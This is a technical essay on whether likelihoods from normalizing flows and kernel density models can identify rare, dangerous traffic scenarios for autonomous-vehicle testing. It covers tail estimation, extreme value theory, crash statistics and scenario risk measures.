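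If the new models rank house numbers the same way their source does, the true density determines the ranking, and better fitting works. If they rank house numbers first regardless of which source they learn from, the design of the models is responsible. The volume calculation above suggests the second result for images, at any practical sample size. For cut-ins with four parameters, a computer could easily draw millions of samples from a known density, and a good flow should match its source closely except where the source almost never produces cut-ins.

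## Can density models of traffic scenarios be trusted, above all in the tail?

Most of the evidence against likelihood comes from small photographs, and the failures found there may not carry over to something as simple as a cut-in described by four numbers. They are more likely to carry over to trajectories and whole traffic scenes, which contain hundreds of numbers that depend closely on each other. Even a model that ranks ordinary traffic correctly can be badly wrong about the rarest cut-ins, where the collisions occur.

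### Tables with few columns

The evidence on tabular data is encouraging. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained a simple normalizing flow on each of the 47 tables in ADBench, a standard anomaly detection benchmark. Most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns. They trained on half of the normal rows and tested on all the remaining rows. The likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods compared. It scored below 0.5 on only one table (0.465), and eight of the other 13 methods also scored below 0.5 on that table.

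Even in a few dimensions, a density model can rank unfamiliar data as more likely than familiar data. A perfect model of a four-dimensional Gaussian does this when the unfamiliar data cluster more tightly around the same centre. Kim and colleagues also reduced images to fewer and fewer independent components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100 photographs and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30, still below the 0.5 expected by chance.

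Correlation between variables matters too. Kim and colleagues estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary, and divided it by the number of columns or pixels. The ratio was at most 2% for four standard image sets and between 39% and 81% for four example tables. They also report that three quarters of the 28 tables on which the flow didn't finish in the top two had a ratio below 40%, but that share means little without the same figure for the other 19 tables.

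By this measure, raw trajectories look more like images than like tables. Deep-Flow's trajectories have 160 coordinates, and two principal components account for over 99% of their variance. This suggests that their intrinsic dimension is at most a few per cent of the number of coordinates, although it is a different estimate of dimension. Kirichenko and colleagues traced the failures on images to flows predicting pixels from their neighbours, and a car's position is very easy to predict from its position a tenth of a second earlier.

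### Brain recordings

No comparable benchmark exists for trajectories, but one exists for another signal that changes over time, the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a continuous flow on two-second EEG segments from 19 channels at 100 measurements per second, or 3,800 numbers per segment. They then altered test recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital, such as a wrong filter setting or swapped electrodes, and measured how well different scores detected the change.

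| Change to the recording | Raw likelihood | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.998 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 |
| Activity below 8 Hz filtered out | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.872 |
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Activity above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |

The reversal is as bad as any on images. Filtering out fast activity and sampling at a higher rate both make the model's input smoother, and smoother signals get higher likelihoods. Segments with completely flat channels got the highest likelihoods. For the recordings sampled at 200 Hz, more training data made detection by likelihood worse.

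The unfamiliar recordings also caused errors. Bomatter and Gouk had a separate network classify EEGs as normal or abnormal, and it was right 80.5% of the time on unaltered segments. When they added a copy of each segment sampled at 200 Hz, overall accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies about 54.5% on the copies. Bishop argued for novelty detection because a network is unreliable where the density of its inputs is low, but here the density model gave higher scores to the inputs on which the classifier did little better than chance. In a car, tracking software that smooths the positions of other vehicles too heavily could cause the same problem, as could the frozen speed sensor in the earlier example.

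### Flows tested against a known density

For real data, nobody can tell whether such scores are errors or the correct density. *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior* (de Bruin, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft, avoided this problem by training simple flows on samples from Gaussians with known parameters. A linear function can turn a standard Gaussian into any other, so this is close to the easiest case of density estimation. On new samples from the training distribution, the flows' log-likelihoods nearly matched the true ones.

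De Bruin then scored samples from almost 300 other Gaussians. The flows handled changes of scale well but greatly overestimated the density after even a fairly small shift of the mean. They did worst on Gaussians with entirely different means and correlations. With 50 dimensions, a band of true density values that kept 97.5% of familiar samples excluded 98% of these outliers on average. The flows' likelihoods for outliers overlapped heavily with those for familiar data, and with 100 dimensions the outliers' likelihoods were slightly higher.

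In a subtler test, de Bruin added a little noise to weaken the correlations and shifted the mean slightly. The true density flagged 38% of these samples, but the flow flagged 2%, no more than its false-alarm rate on familiar data.

Poor fit clearly caused the errors in these experiments, because the correct density would have identified most of the outliers. The fit was poor only where there was no training data to learn from, so the flow still scored well on held-out data. A flow fitted to traffic can have the same defect, but the overlap with outliers grew with the number of dimensions, so it should be smaller for a cut-in with four parameters.

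### Adding vehicles to a scene

The number of vehicles varies between scenes, which creates a problem that photographs of a fixed size don't have. As in any autoregressive model, the log-likelihood of a scene is a sum, here with one term for each vehicle, so the number of terms varies too.

If each vehicle contributes −3 nats to a scene's log-likelihood, a scene with two vehicles scores −6 and one with twenty scores −60, whether or not anyone is in danger. A threshold at −30 would flag every scene with more than ten such vehicles. It would pass a two-vehicle scene in which one driver does something extraordinary and contributes −20, because the total is −23.

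As with the aircraft failure paths of different lengths, the ranking also depends on the units. If the model describes each vehicle by one distance, switching from metres to kilometres changes a log density of −3 nats per vehicle to +3.9. A scene with two vehicles then scores +7.8 and one with twenty scores +78, so the crowded scene now looks more likely. Deep-Flow avoids this by scoring one vehicle at a time.

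Dividing the total by the number of vehicles gives both scenes a score of −3, but it also dilutes the effect of any single vehicle on the score. If one driver scores −13 and everyone else −3, the average is −8 with two vehicles and −3.5 with twenty. Suppose the scores of ordinary vehicles vary independently around −3 with a standard deviation of 2 nats. That driver is then five standard deviations below normal, while the two-vehicle average is 3.5 of its own standard deviations below normal and the twenty-vehicle average only 1.1.

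A fixed threshold on the average also flags scenes with few vehicles too often. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 8% of ordinary scenes with two vehicles average below −5, compared with about four in a million of those with twenty. Switching from the sum to the average therefore shifts the excess flags from busy roads to nearly empty ones.

Averaging over time steps likewise dilutes brief events. One second of erratic steering makes up an eighth of an eight-second recording but only a sixtieth of a one-minute recording. The average also changes with the sampling rate, because a car's next position is easier to predict when the step is shorter.

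Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, encountered this dilution in recordings of speech, where one mispronounced sound is a small part of an utterance. They used F5-TTS, a continuous flow that generates speech and was trained on about 100,000 hours of data, to compute the likelihood of each sound given the rest of the recording. On recordings of 78 children, this separated mispronounced sounds from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.641. A method based on speech recognition reached 0.915, so the recordings did contain the necessary information. Scoring each sound separately prevents dilution, but the usual reversal still occurred within a sound. In one example, a mispronounced vowel in the word "cat" got a higher likelihood than a correct one.

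A tester could also judge a scene by its least likely vehicle, but the threshold must then depend on the number of vehicles. If 1% of ordinary vehicles fall below the threshold, 2% of scenes with two vehicles and 18% of scenes with twenty will raise a false alarm. To cut the false alarm rate to 1% in the larger scenes, the threshold must be so low that only one ordinary vehicle in 2,000 falls below it. A threshold that low lies further into the tail, where the model has the least data.

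Scores for separate vehicles can also miss a dangerous combination. Two cars may each approach a junction in a perfectly ordinary way and still be heading for the same spot. One way to isolate the combination is to compare the joint density with the separate ones:

log p(x₁, x₂) − log p(x₁) − log p(x₂)

The result is strongly negative if drivers normally avoid that combination. It is based on a ratio of densities, so it isn't affected by the units or coordinates used for each vehicle. However, its accuracy depends on how well the model estimates the joint density of combinations that hardly ever occur.

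### Two risk estimates from the same cut-ins

The most direct evidence about the tail of a traffic model comes from the 2,916 motorway cut-ins, each described by four parameters, which should be an easy case. De Gelder and colleagues used their normalizing flow and their kernel density estimate to predict how often a driving program would crash. They started with 10% of the cut-ins (292) and gradually increased the number, repeating the experiment 50 times at each sample size with different random selections.

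Their flow had four layers and a standard Gaussian as its starting distribution. With N recorded cut-ins xᵢ, the kernel density estimate averages its bell curves as follows:

p(x) = (1 / (N·hᵈ)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here d is the number of parameters, K is a standard Gaussian, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the curves. The researchers chose h by leaving out each recording in turn and checking how well the others predicted it.

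The flow described cut-ins in general better than the kernel method did when more than 30% of the data was used. The middle half of the flow's 50 log-likelihood results on held-out cut-ins then lay entirely above the middle half of the kernel method's. With 10% of the data, the kernel method had a slightly higher median.

For extreme cut-ins, the flow lost its advantage. A held-out cut-in counted as extreme if no other exceeded it on all four parameters, or if no other fell below it on all four. The kernel method gave these cut-ins significantly higher likelihoods when the models were fitted to 40% of the data or less, and the two methods did about equally well with more. This definition doesn't single out dangerous cut-ins, since it includes the one at the longest recorded distance as well as the one at the shortest.

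To estimate risk, de Gelder and colleagues simulated a driver model that brakes gently when a cut-in begins to look risky and harder when it becomes critical. For each density, they ran 10,000 simulations with cut-ins drawn from it, then another 10,000 concentrated around the cases with the shortest time to collision, which they corrected for with importance weights. On average, the estimated collision probability was about 40 times higher with the kernel density than with the flow.

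A factor of 40 could decide whether a manufacturer is allowed to sell the car. Suppose the flow predicted one collision per 400,000 cut-ins and the kernel method one per 10,000. De Gelder and Op den Camp measured 4.71 cut-ins per hour on a different route. At that rate, the flow would predict a collision every 85,000 hours of driving and the kernel method one every 2,100 hours.

There is no ground truth for checking which estimate is closer. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge this but still conclude that the kernel method tends to overestimate the tails. That is plausible, but their dataset is too small to confirm it. At the rates above, the expected number of cut-ins in 2,916 recordings that would end in a collision when simulated is 0.3 if the kernel estimate is right and 0.007 if the flow estimate is right. Either way, most samples of this size would contain none. Such small probabilities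 also barely affect the average log-likelihood, so the flow's better overall fit is almost no evidence that its collision rate is accurate.

### Why more simulation can't fix the density

Running more simulations reduces only the random error. The importance weight of a simulated collision is p̂(x)/q(x), where p̂ is the fitted density of cut-ins and q is the density from which the tester drew them. As the number of runs grows, the estimate P̂ settles at the integral of p̂ over all cut-ins that end in a collision. Its ratio to the true probability P is

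P̂ / P = average of p̂(x)/p(x) over collisions as they occur in real traffic

where p is the true density. If p̂ is 40 times too high for the cut-ins that lead to collisions, every one of those collisions gets 40 times too much weight. A hundred times as many runs would make the random error ten times smaller and leave this factor as it is. How well p̂ fits the harmless cut-ins doesn't appear in the formula at all.

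An error in q is much less serious than one in p̂, because the tester knows exactly which density generated the simulated cut-ins and divides by it. De Gelder and colleagues used a kernel estimate for q with both models because they wanted plenty of probability in the tail, so that they wouldn't miss collisions. Too much probability in the tail of p̂, however, would inflate the estimated risk.

Repeating the analysis doesn't reveal the error either. With all 2,916 cut-ins, the 50 kernel estimates were almost identical, because the method always produces the same density from the same data. The flow's estimates varied more in relative terms, since its training starts from random values. Someone who judged each method by how little its results varied between repetitions would choose the kernel estimate, even if it were 40 times too high.

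### Light tails and wide kernels

The flow's estimate may be lower because the flow inherits thin tails from the Gaussian it starts from. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (Hickling and Prangle, 2024) uses a common definition, by which a variable Z has a heavy right tail if E[exp(λZ)] is infinite for every positive λ. Large values of such a variable become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If P(Z > z) falls as 1/z³, for example, doubling z makes the probability eight times smaller. For a Gaussian, going from three standard deviations to six makes it more than a million times smaller.

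Many flows can't turn one kind of tail into the other, because the function T that maps noise to data has a limit L on how much it stretches distances:

|T(a) − T(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|

Such a function is called Lipschitz. For the output to be a distance x from T(0), the noise must be at least x/L from zero, and for Gaussian noise the chance of that falls roughly as exp(−x²/2L²). Hickling and Prangle cite a 2020 proof by Jaini and colleagues that a Lipschitz function of a light-tailed variable is light-tailed, and that several popular kinds of flow are Lipschitz. According to *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026), neural networks made of linear layers and standard activation functions are also Lipschitz, so continuous flows often can't turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed output either.

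The theorem can explain only part of the factor of 40, because it concerns values that go to infinity, whereas the gap between two cars can't fall below zero and speeds are limited. Most collisions happen in the short range between the smallest recorded gaps and zero, where a Lipschitz function could in principle put as much probability as the data required. But hardly any data lie there, so the shape of the network largely determines the density.

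A kernel estimate with Gaussian curves also has light tails by this definition, because far from all the data it falls off like a single bell curve. It still overstates the tail, because it spreads each recording over a range of values. For a cut-in recorded at 6 metres and a bandwidth of 3 metres, the bell curve puts 16% of that recording's share of the probability on gaps below 3 metres and 2% on gaps below zero, which are impossible.

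The bandwidth h has to be fairly wide because the same value applies everywhere. A narrow curve would suit the crowded centre of the data, but it would give almost no density to an isolated recording when the procedure leaves it out. A few isolated cut-ins can therefore increase the bandwidth for every cut-in. The bandwidth also tends to be larger with less data, and de Gelder and colleagues did find higher collision estimates with fewer cut-ins.

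The bandwidth shrinks only slowly as data is added. By the usual rule, the bandwidth h is proportional to N^(−1/(d + 4)), where N is the number of recordings and d the number of parameters. Halving h therefore takes 256 times as many recordings with four parameters, or about 750,000 cut-ins instead of 2,916, and 65,536 times as many with twelve parameters, as in Deep-Flow's trajectories.

Hickling and Prangle describe two remedies for flows, either starting from a distribution with heavier tails or using a function that isn't Lipschitz. Both require deciding how heavy the tails should be. Heavy tails in the starting distribution can also spread to parameters that should have light tails. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) points out that even if each dimension starts with its own kind of tail, layers that mix or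 reorder the dimensions blur the differences between tails. De Gelder and colleagues' flow reorders the four parameters in every layer, so giving the distance heavy tails could also give the car implausible speeds.

Flows can also put too much probability where it doesn't belong, so it isn't safe to assume that they always understate the tail. De Bruin's flows did this with shifted data, and the flow that Johansson and colleagues trained on cut-in trajectories occasionally generated trajectories with a negative duration. They suggest drawing the noise from a narrower Gaussian, which avoids many unrealistic results. However, halving the standard deviation cuts the share of noise values more than two of the original standard deviations from the mean from 5% to 0.006%. The generated trajectories then cover fewer of the real ones and miss the unusual ones that a safety tester needs.

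### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory can estimate a tail without modelling the whole distribution. A safety engineer picks a measure that reaches a fixed value in a collision, such as time to collision, which reaches zero. The engineer then fits a curve to the most extreme recorded values and extends it to the collision value. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes this as the step that turns counts of near misses into an estimate of crash probability.

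There are two standard versions. The block maxima method divides the data into blocks and models the worst value in each. The peaks-over-threshold method models all values beyond a threshold u. Let Y be the negative of the time to collision, so that larger values are worse and a collision corresponds to Y = 0. For a high enough threshold, the theory gives the chance of exceeding it by a further amount y as approximately

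P(Y > u + y | Y > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ is in seconds, and the shape ξ determines whether the tail is heavy (ξ above 0), is exponential (ξ = 0) or ends at a maximum value (ξ below 0). *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits this distribution to near misses in simulated traffic at intersections and scales the result from the period observed to a full year.

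The answer is very sensitive to the shape. Suppose the threshold is a time to collision of 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.3 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Near misses that become collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data may not rule out any of these rows, which range from collisions being impossible to collisions following nearly 2% of near misses. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 10,000 near misses. The method still has an advantage over a density model, because the engineer can see and report the uncertainty in ξ.

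The theory also assumes that the recorded extremes are far enough into the tail for the curve to apply, and that collisions are a more extreme form of the same process. The second assumption is doubtful for some crashes. Most near misses stay near misses because someone brakes or steers away in time. A distracted driver may crash without ever adding a typical near miss to the data. A camera fault in an automated car may cause crashes that the car's successful emergency stops don't predict.

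Researchers also sometimes apply extreme value theory to data that don't meet its assumptions. The theory describes the worst of many values that are at least roughly independent. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which uses sensor data from Waymo's cars, treats each pair of vehicles in conflict as a block and takes its shortest time to collision. But an encounter that lasts a few seconds yields only a short series of values, each of which nearly determines the next.

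Researchers can check extrapolations into the tail where extra samples are easy to obtain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measured the probability p that a model would respond harmfully, for example with instructions for making a toxic gas. They converted p to the score −log(−log p), fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring at least that high, and extended the line to higher scores. With 900 queries they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries resemble the ones users will send, and Jones and colleagues warn that relying on ten values makes it sensitive to chance. Further into the tail, checking becomes difficult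 for language models too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, where plain sampling is infeasible and existing estimators often return zero. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) limits its claims of accuracy to the range that direct sampling could confirm.

### Data that would settle the tail

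To find out which estimate from the 2,916 cut-ins is closer, a tester could record new cut-ins, enter the four numbers for each into the same simulation, and count how many end in a simulated collision. This gives the collision probability without a density model and without waiting for real collisions.

In the example, the kernel estimate gives one collision in 10,000 cut-ins and the flow gives one in 400,000. A sample of 100,000 cut-ins would be enough to tell the two apart, because the kernel estimate predicts ten simulated collisions in it and the flow predicts 0.25. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would record 100,000 cut-ins in about three weeks. Measuring the lower rate to within 10% would take about 40 million cut-ins, which the same fleet would need 23 years to record.

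The new recordings would have to come from the same kind of road as the old ones, with very accurate measurements. If sensor errors turned just one cut-in in 10,000 into a simulated collision, those errors alone would produce the rate that the kernel method predicted. Someone would therefore have to check the video of every cut-in that ended in a simulated collision.

A company with a million recorded cut-ins could test the methods. It could draw 2,916 of them at random, fit a flow and a kernel estimate, and compare the collision rate each predicts with the rate in the full million. If the true rate is around one in 10,000, the full set would contain about 100 simulated collisions, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. Repeating this with many random draws would show whether each method usually overestimates or underestimates the rate, and by how much.

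Even then, the comparison would cover only what the four numbers describe. In de Gelder and colleagues' simulation, the car that cuts in keeps a constant forward speed. A driver who cuts in and then brakes hard gets the same four numbers as one who cuts in and drives on, so the simulation would show no collision where one might occur on the road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that could reduce test driving on public roads and finds none that could fully replace it.

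## Are rare situations the dangerous ones?

Traffic can be common and safe, common and dangerous, rare and safe, or rare and dangerous. Low likelihood would be a good warning of danger if nearly all traffic were of the first or last kind.

| | Little danger | Serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Driving at a steady speed on a clear road | Following another car too closely |
| Rare | A carnival float parked well off the road | A car coming the wrong way down a motorway |

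Close following is common. In *How corner is a corner case?*, Liu and colleagues measured the shortest post-encroachment time between one car and any vehicle around it in seven-second clips of German motorway traffic. For two cars in the same lane, this is the gap in seconds. The shortest time was one second or less in 32% of clips with three to five vehicles, and in 61% of those with nine or more. If the car in front makes an emergency stop, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes no harder than that car needs a gap of at least 1.5 seconds to avoid hitting it. A density model fitted to this traffic would probably treat a one-second gap as ordinary.

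Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to deal with rare but harmless scenes in *nuReasoning*, a collection of 20,000 unusual clips from the logs of Motional, a driverless-car company. They counted an unusual object or event only if it made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. A model that interprets images scored the clips for difficulty, and human experts then rejected 18% of its selections. Requiring a change in behaviour excludes the parked float, but it may also exclude a hazard that the car failed to notice, since the car would have driven on as before.

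### What crash records show

*Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) sorts US crashes into 36 scenarios by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand and what made the crash imminent. The scenarios form nine groups, which cover about 5.02 million police-reported crashes a year, 24,534 of them fatal.

*Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how common each type of crash is among those in which a car or other light vehicle made the critical move. Rear-end conflicts account for about 34%, crossing paths for 23%, lane changes for 13% and road departures for 11%. Opposite-direction crashes make up only about 2%, but 3.23% of them are fatal, compared with 0.49% across all nine groups. An opposite-direction crash is therefore between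 six and seven times as likely to kill someone as the average crash.

Multiplying the 2% share by this higher fatality rate suggests that opposite-direction crashes account for roughly 13% of the fatal crashes, if the average rate is about the same for crashes in which the light vehicle made the critical move. A tester who went by crash counts alone would give them far too little attention, but one who looked only at this rare type would miss about 87% of the fatal crashes. Common types can be deadly too. In the second most common group, where paths cross, the crashes to expect are angle collisions. According to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*, angle collisions killed about 8,400 people in the US in 2024, more than any other kind of collision between motor vehicles.

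These figures compare rare crashes with common crashes, not rare situations with common ones. The share of crashes that belong to a given type depends on how often drivers get into that situation as well as on how dangerous it is:

P(type | crash) = P(crash | type) · P(type) / P(crash)

Suppose drivers spend 40% of their time following another vehicle. If 34% of crashes are rear-end crashes, then following is slightly less dangerous per minute than driving in general, because 34/40 is 0.85. Suppose also that following with a gap of under a second takes up 5% of driving time and leads to half of the rear-end crashes, or 17% of all crashes. Following that closely would be 3.4 times as dangerous as average, because 17/5 is 3.4. Both calculations use the same crash records, but they differ in exposure, the share of driving time spent in each situation, which the records don't contain.

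The answer also depends on how broadly we define a situation. Meeting an oncoming car on a two-lane road is extremely common and hardly ever ends in a crash, but it is rare and very dangerous when that car has crossed the centre line. A head-on crash with that car belongs to both categories, so it can be evidence that common situations are dangerous or that rare ones are.

### Measuring danger directly

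Testers can also search recordings for danger without asking what is rare. Puphal, Ramtekkar and Nishimiya (2025), in *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, did this with the collection on which Guillen-Perez trained Deep-Flow. Their model takes each road user's position and speed at one moment and assumes that it continues at that speed along the path it later took. A bell curve around the predicted position represents the uncertainty, and widens with time. The overlap between two road users' curves gives the probability P(s) that they collide s seconds ahead, and the risk adds this up over eight seconds:

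R = ∫₀⁸ S(s) · P(s)/Δt ds

Here Δt is the length of a time step, and the weight S(s) falls with time because people may still avoid the collision. With the researchers' settings, a possible collision four seconds ahead counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one.

The risk filter was compared with Kalman difficulty, which flags road users who end up more than 10 metres from where a simple extrapolation would put them after eight seconds. Of 67.8 million road users, the risk filter flagged more than 1.5 million (2.3%) that Kalman difficulty did not. The situations flagged by the risk filter included close car-following.

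The 2.3% shows that many road users can exceed a risk threshold while moving very predictably, and a density model usually scores predictable movement highly. It doesn't measure the overlap between danger and rarity, because Puphal and colleagues didn't compare risk with likelihood. The threshold was also low, at a risk of one in a billion, and the flagged cases included pedestrians walking past each other, so many of the 1.5 million were surely in no real danger.

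Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measure how hard an accident is to avoid. Their program works out every position the car could reach in the next half-second, given its limits on steering and acceleration. It discards positions that are off the road or in collision with another vehicle, then repeats the process from each remaining position until the scenario ends, which leaves only the safe paths.

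A scenario ranks as harder if the car has fewer safe paths, if a larger share of its possible paths end in a collision, or if the safe paths need more steering and braking. It also ranks as harder if the car must act earlier or if the safe paths are narrow, meaning that at some point the car has few options left. In one example, two cars approach from behind and the tested car can escape only by changing lanes immediately.

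Ghodsi and colleagues used simulated attackers to cause accidents and found that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of them by acting about two seconds before impact. They consider a crash that nobody could avoid useless as a test, however dangerous it is. None of their measures depends on how often a scenario occurs. Their calculation assumes that the other vehicles stick to their paths whatever the tested car does, so it can be wrong when another driver would have made room.

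A third approach includes what drivers perceive. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) define risk as the product of two quantities. The first is a field in front of the car that represents where a driver expects a collision and reaches further ahead at higher speeds. The second is the severity of a collision, which grows with the other vehicle's kinetic energy and with the speed difference. They calculated this risk for recorded trajectories and trained a network to predict it from the preceding movements, so that it can screen large collections quickly.

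They tested the network on FLUID, a set of recordings from busy urban junctions with labels for dangerous events.

| Measure | AUROC | Dangerous cases among the 1,000 ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash | 0.493 | 59.3% |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.501 | 58.4% |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | 0.676 | 73.2% |
| PODAR, an earlier risk model | 0.726 | 76.8% |
| Combined perceived and physical risk | 0.792 | 79.9% |

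Two standard danger measures did no better than guessing on these labels, so designing a measure to track danger doesn't guarantee that it will. The combined measure's 80% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because a measure that ranks at random found 58% dangerous cases, which means more than half of all the cases probably carry the danger label. Deep-Flow's AUROC of 0.766 comes from different recordings and labels, so we can't tell from it whether likelihood does better or worse than these measures.

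### Unfamiliar scenes and uncertain planners

All these measures describe the scene and the movements in it, but danger also depends on the system that has to respond. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night is in more danger from a car that relies on cameras than from one that also has lidar.

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checks both the scene and the response of the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. It uses a continuous flow, fitted to the planner's internal features, to score how familiar the scene is. A second network estimates whether the chosen path will cause a collision or leave the drivable area. *REDOUBT* combines both scores with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

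The researchers tested REDOUBT with four planners in simulations based on nuPlan, a large set of driving records with 73 types of scenario. They called the more frequent half of the types familiar and the rarer types, which make up 5% of the data, unfamiliar. They counted a scene as unsafe if it was unfamiliar or if the planner committed a violation, such as an avoidable collision. REDOUBT caught 90.53% of the unsafe scenes.

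| Scenes counted as unsafe | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Rare, with a violation, caught | 78.64% |
| Rare, without a violation, caught | 10.73% |
| Familiar, with a violation, caught | 1.16% |
| Missed | 9.47% |

The table supports a link between rarity and danger less strongly than it first appears to. Familiar scenes with violations would make up only 10.6% of the total even if they accounted for all the missed scenes. But the table leaves out familiar scenes without violations, so it doesn't give the chance of a violation in either kind of scene. The shares also depend on the mix of scenes tested. Familiar types are 19 times as common as rare ones in the full data. If the researchers had tested equal numbers of each, adjusting to that proportion would raise the figure for familiar scenes with violations from 1.16 to about 22, against 78.64 for rare scenes with violations.

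The table has a second row only because Wang and colleagues count every rare scene as unsafe. They argue that a planner can be overconfident in a situation it hasn't learned, so an uneventful run wasn't necessarily safe. This is a reasonable precaution, but their 90.53% can't be evidence that rare scenes are dangerous, because it is partly based on that assumption.

A check for rarity would miss the familiar scenes with violations. In one, the car turned left through dense traffic, a type of situation that the planner's training data included. The path the planner chose still led to a collision, and so did the alternatives. Such a failure is consistent with Bishop's argument, because a task can be hard even with plenty of training data.

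Among the rare scenes that REDOUBT caught, the PLUTO planner completed 17% without a violation, while PlanScope completed only 8%. REDOUBT may have caught somewhat different scenes for each planner, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the rarity of a scenario type was the same for all four planners, so a tester can't use it to predict which of them will fail.

### Requesting a percentile of danger

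Liu and colleagues combine danger and rarity by measuring how extreme a situation is on a scale of danger. Their method has five steps.

1. Choose a danger measure Y for which smaller values are worse. They use the shortest post-encroachment time between the car and any surrounding vehicle over the next seven seconds, capped at four seconds.
2. Learn how Y is distributed in natural traffic, given the history H, which is about the last second of movement. The result is F_H(y), the probability that Y will be y or less.
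3. Request a percentile p. The target is the value that a share 1 − p of natural futures would reach or fall below:

   q_H(p) = the smallest y for which F_H(y) ≥ 1 − p

4. Generate movements for all the vehicles with a diffusion model, and steer them towards the target during the last 15 of its 50 steps.
5. Measure Y in the generated scene and look up its percentile in the same distribution.

The second step is the hardest, because every recorded history has only one future. A network therefore learns from 9,913 clips together and has to infer which histories lead to similar outcomes. For each clip, training minimizes

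∫₀⁴ [F_H(y) − 1{Y ≤ y}]² dy

where 1{Y ≤ y} is 1 if the recorded value was y or less, and 0 otherwise. This penalizes the network at every threshold y for the difference between the predicted probability and what happened.

Liu and colleagues made 1,440 requests, using 96 histories, five percentiles from 0.1 to 0.9, and three random starting points for each. The generated scene was within 0.05 of the requested percentile in 1,422 cases, or 98.75%. Without steering, the same generator met only 25% of the requests, although it received the percentile and the target as inputs. The method also met 98.6% of requests for time to collision when one car follows another, without retraining the generator.

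The percentile F_H(y) is the total probability of all futures in which Y is y or less. It therefore stays the same if an engineer records the inverse of the time instead, as long as larger values then count as worse.

The answer can depend on how danger is measured. A car that follows one second behind another at the same speed has a post-encroachment time of one second and an infinite time to collision. The situation may be fairly extreme by the first measure and harmless by the second. Neither measure includes how severe a crash would be.

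The percentile also depends on the reference traffic. If drivers in dense traffic habitually follow too closely, their habit will rank as normal. On a nearly empty road, a request for 0.9 may produce a safe scene, since even the worst tenth of natural futures there could be safe.

The same estimated distribution is used to set the generator's target and to score the result, so the 98.75% measures how well the generator hits the target but not whether the target is right. In a separate check against 11,649 recorded clips, the distribution was accurate to within about one percentage point, on average, for the critical outcomes between the 70th and 95th percentiles. That is good, but crashes lie much further out. If one future in a million ends in a crash, the crash is at the 99.9999th percentile, and about 10,000 training clips provide very little information about it.

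The researchers also had a simple rule-based planner drive the car. It braked hard in 3.8% of the scenes requested at 0.1, 4.5% at 0.7 and 12.9% at 0.9, so the danger to this planner rose sharply only near the end of the scale. When the critical vehicle was in front, the planner controlled the gap, and the median gap was 1.53 seconds at both 0.1 and 0.9. When the critical vehicle was closing in from behind, the median gap fell from 1.79 to 0.86 seconds. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and couldn't react, which probably exaggerates the danger from behind. Even so, the same request was a harder test when the planner couldn't control the gap.

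Liu and colleagues suggest that testing a planner at many percentiles could give an estimate of how often it fails in natural traffic. If the distribution is correct, natural futures are spread evenly over the percentiles, so a plain average of the failure rates gives the estimate. Their results allow a rough check. The average rate of hard braking over the five percentiles is 5.7%, whereas the planner braked hard in 3.1% of the recorded futures. The second figure comes from only three cases in 96, so the two may well agree. But the scenes at 0.9 have a fifth of the weight in the average, and the rate changes fastest there, so a serious estimate would need many more percentiles near the top.

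### Scarce training data

The best argument for treating rare situations as dangerous is that automated systems have had the least exposure to them. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which 11 rare types of scenario, such as flocks of birds crossing the road, made up 0.03% of 6.4 million miles of driving, or about 1,900 miles if the percentage refers to distance.

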